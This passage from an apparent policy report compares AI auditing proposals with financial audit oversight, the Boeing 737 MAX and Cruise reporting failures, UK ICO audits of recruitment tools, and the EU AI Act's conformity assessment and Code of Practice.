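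Companies could answer part of the question by asking their auditors for the draft reports, which audit firms are free to share with a client's audit committee. Otherwise, outsiders will have to wait to see whether more companies correct their published accounts in the next few years.

### Pressure on the inspectors

Kramer's suspicion has a political background. In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that a change of members is normal under a new administration, and that Logothetis is a retired EY auditor.

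The PCAOB's budget has shrunk as well. Its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* set out plans to cut spending by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and staff from 864 to 817. The PCAOB has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. In 2025, it brought 37 disciplinary cases, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026)). Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported that by August 2026 it was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

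The PCAOB's legal footing is uncertain too. In 2024, the Supreme Court largely stopped the SEC from seeking fines for fraud before its in-house judges. Thomson Reuters' *After Jarkesy, three auditor suits test the PCAOB’s enforcement powers* describes auditors' attempts to extend that ruling to the PCAOB, which is not a federal agency but counts as part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Trump administration's Justice Department has defended the PCAOB in court, even though House Republicans tried to abolish it (Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025)).

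Logothetis argues that inspections need to change, for nonpolitical reasons. Inspectors look at about 55 of the thousands of audits a large firm carries out, and the firms try to guess which. He recalls from his career that firms sent "an army of people" to go over the files of clients that seemed likely to be chosen (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*). Good results on files prepared this way are weak evidence about the rest. He wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality control system and to test whether it works with less predictable file reviews.

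The history he cites also shows the danger in this plan. At the cable company Adelphia, which collapsed in 2002, the auditor's system correctly flagged the client as risky and assigned a special reviewer. The SEC alleged that the reviewer made no effective difference to the audit. An inspector who looked mainly at the system's design might have approved it. Logothetis says file reviews will continue, and how well the plan works will depend heavily on how many there are.

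### Wirecard: when the client forges the evidence

Enron's auditors could see much of what was wrong, whereas EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, relied on false evidence. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. In June 2020, it refused to sign the latest set because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that the company claimed to hold in the Philippines. Days later, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency the same week.

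The Financial Times reported that for three years EY, Wirecard's auditor, relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about large sums that Wirecard said it held there. Asking a bank to confirm a balance is a routine audit step, and Germany already had published auditing standards and a public overseer of auditors. KPMG, which Wirecard hired for a special investigation after press reports of fraud, said in April 2020 that it could not verify the disputed business. The German overseer fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies in 2023, after shareholders had lost nearly everything.

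A company determined to commit fraud can deceive an auditor who accepts its own documents, and inspecting the auditor's files afterwards comes too late for the people who relied on the audit. Evidence from someone the company does not control is a better defence. A cloud provider, for example, could confirm how much computing power an AI developer used in a training run. But no outsider holds a comparable record of which safety tests the developer ran and discarded, or what its staff said about the results.

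Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditors cannot yet meet this challenge. They think present techniques and organisations cannot achieve the top two of their four assurance levels, including the one that would rule out serious deception. The best current audits reach the first level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.

### The proposals for AI

The main proposals would give each job in the financial system to a counterpart in AI.

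| Job | US company accounts | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the report | Management | The developer |
| Sets the criteria | Financial Accounting Standards Board | Laws, industry practice and the developer's own policies |
| Sets the auditing standards | PCAOB | An AI audit standards board |
| Audits | Accounting firms | Private AI auditors |
| Oversees the auditors | PCAOB | A non-profit "auditor of auditors" |

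Brundage and colleagues explicitly model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB. Its standards would be written by a non-profit body, which they hope could keep pace with the companies, and the government would have the final say over them to give them legitimacy. They also want standard contracts, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. Until that body exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for published reviews of how good the audits are.

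The PCAOB's recent history shows a risk in the government's role in that plan. An overseer has legal weight when its standards need official approval, but the officials who approve them can also weaken it. The threat of withdrawing an auditor's accreditation is also hard to carry out when there are few auditors, and AI has even fewer experienced ones than finance. Andersen's collapse left four big accounting firms, and a regulator would hesitate to reduce them to three.

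*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the current rush to publish AI auditing standards is harmful because the standards are inconsistent, companies ignore them and they soon go out of date. Within about a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images, so a standard written for its first version would have missed much of what the product could do. Software such as AutoGPT then turned text-only models into agents that carried out multi-step plans, a risk no earlier audit had tested for. The paper calls for a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods, examines how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product, and includes people whom AI might harm.

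### Can anyone audit without settled criteria?

The most serious objection to copying financial auditing is that AI auditors often have no agreed definition of a safe model. Accounting involves a lot of judgement, but its rules are detailed and its unit is money, so an accountant knows what the accounts should look like. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems across industries and found that nearly all had specific standards. They contrast these with audits of companies' environmental and social records, where the criteria are so broad that a certificate can become "cheap talk". An official overseer could make the problem worse by lending its authority to opinions that mean little.

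One reply is that audits can begin before the standards are complete. US law began to require audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public in the 1930s, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board was not founded until 1973. Auditors and regulators developed much of the present rulebook while audits were already under way. This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI, because companies in the 1930s already had ledgers and bank statements that an auditor could compare, whereas AI developers have no common form of record. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly thinks the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, needs records made at the time of each decision and truly independent verification.

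A stronger reply is that an auditor can check many of a developer's statements without first deciding what counts as safe. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, as distinct from evaluation, which needs settled criteria. If a developer reports that it tested the final version of a model, that the model refused 98% of dangerous requests and that no member of the safety team objected to the release, an auditor with enough access can find out whether each claim is true. This approach would not catch a company that promises very little and keeps its promise, as the audits of Facebook under the EU's platform law showed.

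A standing board would help with the rest only if it worked much faster than the PCAOB. Manheim and colleagues expect an AI standard to be inadequate within a year of being written. The PCAOB published a consultation paper on its new quality control standard for audit firms in 2020 and adopted the standard in 2024. In June 2026, it proposed removing parts of the standard, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

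## Regulators checking companies' own reports: Boeing, Cruise and UK recruitment software

The PCAOB inspects the auditors who check companies, but a regulator can also deal with companies directly. The US aviation regulator lets Boeing's own employees approve much of the company's work on the regulator's behalf. US road safety agencies order driverless-car firms to report their crashes, and the UK's data protection regulator has sent staff to examine makers of recruitment software. These regulators have legal powers that no private auditor has, yet they depended on the companies for much of what they knew.

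### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for each new aircraft design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to it. US law allows the FAA to delegate much of the checking to qualified people in the industry, and other countries' regulators do the same. Previously, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Since the FAA introduced its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme in 2005, Boeing has chosen the representatives itself. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them.

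The fullest account of how this worked is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but many of its figures come from the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of aviation authorities.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, well-understood work and keep anything new or safety-critical. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. The international panel found that the tasks the FAA first kept and then delegated included safety documents on the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes.

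The panel found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for about 1,500 Boeing representatives. Some of the engineers were new and had little certification experience. The representatives also communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers and advisers. The FAA had wanted fewer queries from individual representatives, but the panel concluded that the arrangement kept them from raising concerns freely.

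Boeing's large role in certifying its own aircraft was common among US manufacturers. In 2018, four of them approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA could also cite a strong safety record, with one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018. A separate committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective but recommended improvements.

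### What Boeing did not pass on

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

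Boeing staff had noticed parts of the problem years earlier. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

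In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan. Boeing disputes this interpretation and says the team decided to keep using the name MCAS. In 2015 a representative asked whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble, and in 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing considered the second question, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor changes, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

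In March 2016, Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The FAA shares the blame because its offices did not tell each other what they knew about MCAS, and it began its first detailed study of the system only in January 2019, after the first crash. The study's unfinished draft concluded that Boeing had followed FAA regulations in what it disclosed. The committee also conceded that not every failure to speak up broke a rule. The representatives' job was to check the aircraft against specific requirements, and none obliged them to pass on an alarming simulator result. Staff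 at an AI company who see a bad result in an internal test can be in a similar position if the law requires reports only on certain tests.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The committee's staff had about 600,000 pages of records and knew which system had failed, whereas an FAA engineer in 2016 would have seen worries about many other systems too. The ten-second response is harder to excuse, because it contradicted an assumption that Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on.

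### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of 737 MAX certification, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Among those who had perceived pressure, 80% had encountered it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to the FAA and their jobs at Boeing.

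The survey measured perceptions, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. This is a weak defence, because an employee can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. The committee got the survey from a whistleblower.

FAA staff had similar complaints about their own agency. Only a quarter of staff in its aviation safety organisation answered a survey in 2019 and 2020, but 43% of those who did thought the agency delegated too much or inappropriately, and 49% expected it not to address safety concerns. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

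### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, Congress addressed several of these failures in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about a design, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and they face civil penalties if they knowingly withhold it. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it can delegate the decision on whether a critical design feature complies.

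The Act also requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer chooses as representatives, and prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work. But Boeing still employs its representatives. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that made retaliation harder. It also found that opportunities for retaliation remained, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

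A case from around the same time suggests that the panel was right to worry. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX that the representative had found did not comply, in order to meet the delivery schedule. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reports that Boeing has since paid a $3.1 million fine for 737 production and safety violations, and that the payment was not publicly disclosed at the time.

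Earlier fines had been small too. Boeing paid $12 million in 2015 to settle a group of FAA cases, and risked another $24 million if it broke the settlement. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion over the five years in which most of the violations occurred. The criminal case over the 737 MAX cost far more. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to resolve a charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken that agreement, but they reached another deal, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

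### How much Boeing certifies now

The FAA began issuing every airworthiness certificate for the 737 MAX itself in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, with the company and the agency alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has been allowed to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA also renewed Boeing's wider authority under the ODA programme for three years in May 2025 (FAA, 2026).

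Airways (2026) points out that the July decision covers individual aircraft and does not put Boeing in charge of approving designs. The fatal flaw in the 737 MAX was in its design, so taking final inspections away from Boeing would not by itself have prevented the crashes.

Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test Boeing's inspectors, because if they were more lenient than the government's, they should have found fewer faults in similar aircraft. The FAA says the findings were comparable over eight months, but its announcement gives no figures. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the agency was comparing their findings with its own, just as some of the Gujarat auditors knew about the backchecks. The FAA no longer has that regular comparison because the alternation has ended, although it says it will continue its own inspections and audits.

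Government inspection at the end of the production line also has limits. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, and investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The FAA was issuing all the 737 MAX's airworthiness certificates when Boeing delivered that aircraft, but an inspector cannot easily see bolts behind a finished cabin wall. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, argues that returning the final checks to Boeing will free inspectors to look for defects earlier in production. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA has raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

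In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The audit could show whether the FAA is using its inspectors well.

### Cruise leaves out part of a crash

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a clearer duty to tell regulators what went wrong. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies that operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes quickly and update their reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls permits to test and run driverless cars in the state.

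On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said it saw video of the crash only up to the car's first stop, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Another government agency later told the DMV about it. The DMV asked for the complete video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

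Cruise's first report to NHTSA and its ten-day update also omitted the dragging, which was the strongest evidence of a fault in Cruise's software. A car might be unable to avoid a pedestrian whom another car has thrown into the road, but driving on with a person underneath is a failure that other cars running the same software could repeat. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the fault.

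Cruise first insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video, then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video and let regulators draw their own conclusions, but a poor internet connection had interfered. No one had described the dragging aloud, though at least 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

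Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The law firm's report was critical and had disclosed most of the damaging facts. But the law firm, which Cruise had paid, reached a milder conclusion about intent than the one Cruise later admitted to prosecutors.

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
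| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The fines total about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise much more. The company stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason. Still, the risk of losing its permit gives a company a stronger reason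 to be candid than fines of this size do.

Cruise was also easier to punish than Boeing's representatives because it had sent the government a written account that omitted the most important fact. A duty to report does not guarantee honesty, but it can make an incomplete report an offence in itself.

### The UK visits makers of recruitment software

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited developers and providers of AI tools that find, screen and select job applicants. It did not wait for complaints or for the companies to report on themselves. The ICO issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. The companies accepted all the recommendations in full or in part.

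The ICO (2024) found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with legally protected characteristics. Others guessed a person's gender or ethnicity from their name, as some of New York's bias auditors also did. Some collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. Hunton adds that the auditors found a lack of accuracy testing at some companies.

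An audit limited to New York's impact ratios could not have produced these findings, because a tool can select men and women at the same rate while its maker secretly stores the details of people who never applied for a job. But the ICO judged the companies against data protection law, and did not design its audits to produce a comparable measure of which groups each tool favours.

The companies took part voluntarily, which probably made access quicker and conversations franker, but the sample may lean towards firms with less to hide. The audits excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*, so they missed some of the most contentious products. The ICO's announcement does not name the companies, so a job seeker cannot use it to find out whether a particular employer's software had problems.

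The follow-up is difficult to judge. The ICO announced on 6 November 2024 that it had confirmed the companies had carried out its recommendations, but the same announcement quotes one of them as "actively working to implement" the agreed actions. That company may have given its statement before the final check, or the ICO may have counted some work in progress as complete. The announcement does not explain how the ICO checked.

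The ICO held a webinar for developers and recruiters in January 2025 to share the lessons. In its AI and biometrics strategy, published in June 2025, it promised to scrutinise automated decisions in recruitment, including those of large employers and recruitment platforms. That would extend its work from the companies that make the tools to those that use them. Neither step shows whether the audited companies kept the changes they had made.

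### What the regulators could see for themselves

Each regulator could gather some evidence without the company, but it was seldom the evidence that mattered most.

| Regulator | Could see without the company's help | Needed the company for |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, on the 737 MAX | Accident reports and the public record of earlier aircraft | Design documents, simulator results and engineers' concerns |
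| California DMV and NHTSA, on Cruise | Police reports, witnesses and the scene of the crash | The car's video and software records |
| ICO, on recruitment tools | Websites, privacy notices and complaints | Databases, internal tests and the tools' inner workings |

All these regulators had legal powers to demand information. The ICO could have required the companies to accept an assessment if they had refused. The FAA and the DMV had difficulty because they did not know what information was missing. Unless the law already requires a company to disclose its simulator results, an official can order it to hand one over only if the official suspects that the result exists.

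In both the Boeing and Cruise cases, outsiders learned important facts from someone other than the company's spokespeople. A whistleblower gave Congress Boeing's survey, and another agency told the DMV about the dragging. Regulators can make such disclosures more likely by protecting employees who come forward and by comparing what a company has told each agency. An AI developer that reports an incident to several authorities will find it harder to withhold facts if those authorities talk to one another.

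### Should regulators do the checking?

The usual objection to having regulators check companies' reports is that governments lack the staff. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. The FAA's record supports their concern, because the agency has certified aircraft for decades but could assign only 24 engineers to its largest manufacturer. A new AI regulator would probably struggle to match the staff of a leading developer.

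Yet private auditors would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. They might pay better, but the money would come from the companies they audit unless that arrangement changed. The FAA's shortage also resulted partly from its own choices. The inspector general found that the agency had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed, and that its oversight often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious hazards. More staff alone would not have fixed that, just as doubling inspections in Gujarat had little effect when the extra visits were badly targeted.

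A regulator can also become too close to the industry. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. An agency that has approved a product also has some reason to defend the approval rather than admit a mistake, and this would be a danger for any authority that licensed AI models before release. After the Ethiopian crash, authorities in China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. They provided a useful second opinion because they could act without the FAA's permission.

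The best argument for regulators is that they can force a company to stop. A private auditor who learned that Cruise had hidden that its car had dragged a pedestrian could have written a critical report or resigned, but could not have taken the cars off the road or prosecuted Cruise for a false report. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, can likewise demand information from developers and fine them. Such powers help only if officials use them. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could look for breaches of the city's hiring law without waiting for a complaint, but seldom did.

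A regulator need not do all the testing itself. In 2022, four UK regulators, including the ICO, published a discussion paper on auditing algorithms, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin has summarised. They worried about a "wild west" in which anyone could sell audits without showing that their work was good. They considered accrediting private auditors, which would reduce the number of inspections regulators had to carry out, but warned that this could weaken accountability if nobody required the auditors to be open about their results. They also discussed banning the use of a harmful system until its owner had fixed it.

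The UK has since adopted a version of this division of labour for data protection. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the ICO order a company to commission a report from a person the ICO approves. The company can nominate someone, but the ICO can reject the nominee and choose its own. The company under investigation still pays for the report, but it can no longer count on hiring the most sympathetic expert.

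## The EU AI Act and ISO 42001: self-assessment against published standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, the maker of a recruitment tool will check its own product before selling it. No regulator or outside auditor has to review the result. The law relies on written requirements that apply to every maker, and on penalties for falsely claiming to meet them. Companies can also pay for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI.

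### What a standard adds to a self-audit

A company that writes its own criteria can adjust them once it has seen the results. A published standard makes this harder. Suppose a standard required makers of recruitment software to measure error rates separately for men and women on at least 1,000 past applications, and to keep the data. An inspector could ask for the records two years later and redo the calculation. Missing records would themselves be a breach. If the maker had signed a declaration that it met the standard, and the declaration was false, the authorities could punish it without proving that the tool had harmed anyone. US prosecutors had a similar advantage with Cruise's written crash report.

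How much a published standard helps depends on how precise it is. An inspector can hardly check compliance with a rule that only asks for "appropriate" accuracy, and the company can define the word to suit itself, as Meta did with "timely" under the EU's platform law.

### A recruitment tool checks itself

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a minor task, such as sorting files, and does not materially influence decisions. New York's hiring law has a similar exemption, but the European one is harder to abuse. It does not cover software that profiles people, as a ranking tool does. A maker that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities on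 request.

The company has to manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias and gaps, and design it to keep logs and let a person oversee it. The company must also write technical documentation and instructions for users, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. To support this work, it needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its products, with named people responsible.

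The self-audit itself takes only a few lines in Annex VI, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The company makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system contains what the Act requires, such as procedures for testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents.
2. It examines its technical documentation and judges whether the system meets the requirements. For the ranking tool, it would look at how the software treats different groups and whether a recruiter can overrule it.
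3. It verifies that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The evidence for these steps comes from test reports written during development, so no new test is required. The documentation must include these reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it. It must keep the paperwork for ten years. If it later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

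National authorities can demand the documentation and the training data, and in some circumstances the source code. A maker can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. These fines are much larger than New York's $1,500 a day, but they deter makers only if authorities check for breaches. If an authority examined a random 2% of tools each year, a given tool would have a 90% chance of going five years without an examination.

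Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object that under Annex VI nobody checks after the self-audit whether the company follows its own procedures or monitors its system as required. They argue that a single inspection is not enough to judge software whose behaviour can drift or is hard to predict. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves outside assessors and would gain from more outside assessment. But the objection is sound, because a ranking tool can become more biased as it learns from recruiters' choices.

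### When an outsider has to check

According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 43*, internal control is the only procedure for seven of the Act's eight groups of listed uses, including employment, education and law enforcement. The exception is biometrics, such as systems that identify people by their faces. Makers of biometric systems may check themselves only if they have fully applied official European standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity.

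Under *Annex VII*, in the European Commission's online version of the Act, a notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and it returns for periodic audits. The maker normally chooses and pays the body. The maker must declare that it has not applied to another body at the same time, which makes it harder to shop around for a certificate, but it can choose a different body for its next product.

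AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure for that product. Jacobs and colleagues found a gap in this arrangement, because the Act treats such AI as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices do not need one, even when a failure could kill the patient, so the high-risk rules do not apply to AI used as a safety component in them. Jacobs and colleagues also warned that a draft amendment would have let some assessors examine a company's procedures without examining the AI system. The final text requires assessors to examine both.

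The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and changed who picks the assessor in a few cases. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. The company still pays for the assessment, but the Commission gives the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job at once if it does it badly.

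| System | Who checks before sale | Who picks the checker | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | The maker | No outside checker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system that does not fully apply official standards | Notified body | Usually the maker | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, built on the maker's own general-purpose model | Notified body | Usually the Commission | 2 December 2027 |
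| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Notified body | The maker | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's role is the closest thing in EU law to the Gujarat reform. That role covers very few products, because almost everything on the high-risk list is self-assessed and AI in regulated products is excluded.

### Standards that have not arrived

The Act's requirements are broad, and European standards are supposed to supply the detail. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised". A maker that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that the system complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. The Commission noted in its request that the presumption applies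 only to the requirements that the standard covers.

The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One harmonised standard now exists, EN 18286 on quality management systems, which gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It gives a company a clear way to organise its procedures, record-keeping and control over a product's life, and its publishers wrote in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". The standards on matters such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity are still in development, so the maker of the ranking tool can check its management against official criteria but not its software.

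Until the missing standards appear, the maker of a face recognition system will need a notified body to assess the system, while the maker of a recruitment tool will still do its own assessment and will have to decide what the law's general wording means.

Lawmakers cited delays to the standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready. A system already on the market when the rules start can stay on sale without a conformity assessment as long as its design does not change significantly. Recruitment software changes often, so a product still under development may not keep this exemption for long, but the exemption gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027.

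There is also a dispute about who writes these standards and who may read them. Companies supply many of the experts on the committees, and the public usually has to buy the finished documents. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest could require free access to them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the drafting process remains contentious. A job applicant who wants to know what "unbiased" means for a ranking tool has a fair claim to see the definition and how the committee arrived at it.

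### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has not yet asked for standards on these models. Developers can instead follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, so they may still have to show that they complied with the law.

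The safety chapter goes further than internal control, because signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model as well as evaluating it themselves. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

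Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating the full exercise for a minor update would waste scarce experts' time, and few organisations can test for biological weapons risks under proper security. But the developer decides whether its new model resembles the old one and whether a candidate evaluator is qualified. It has to justify these decisions in a report to the AI Office, so the AI Office will determine how narrow the exceptions are. The developer also chooses the evaluator.

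The Code requires the developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Assurance falls to the internal auditor, who checks whether the people assigned the other three are carrying them out.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or deeper access, including to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever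 is higher. The AI Office could use these powers to run a rough equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks, but nothing requires it to do so regularly or at random. A developer that expects an evaluation only after an incident has less to fear.

For products that a company builds on its own models, the 2026 amendments added powers to enter offices in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

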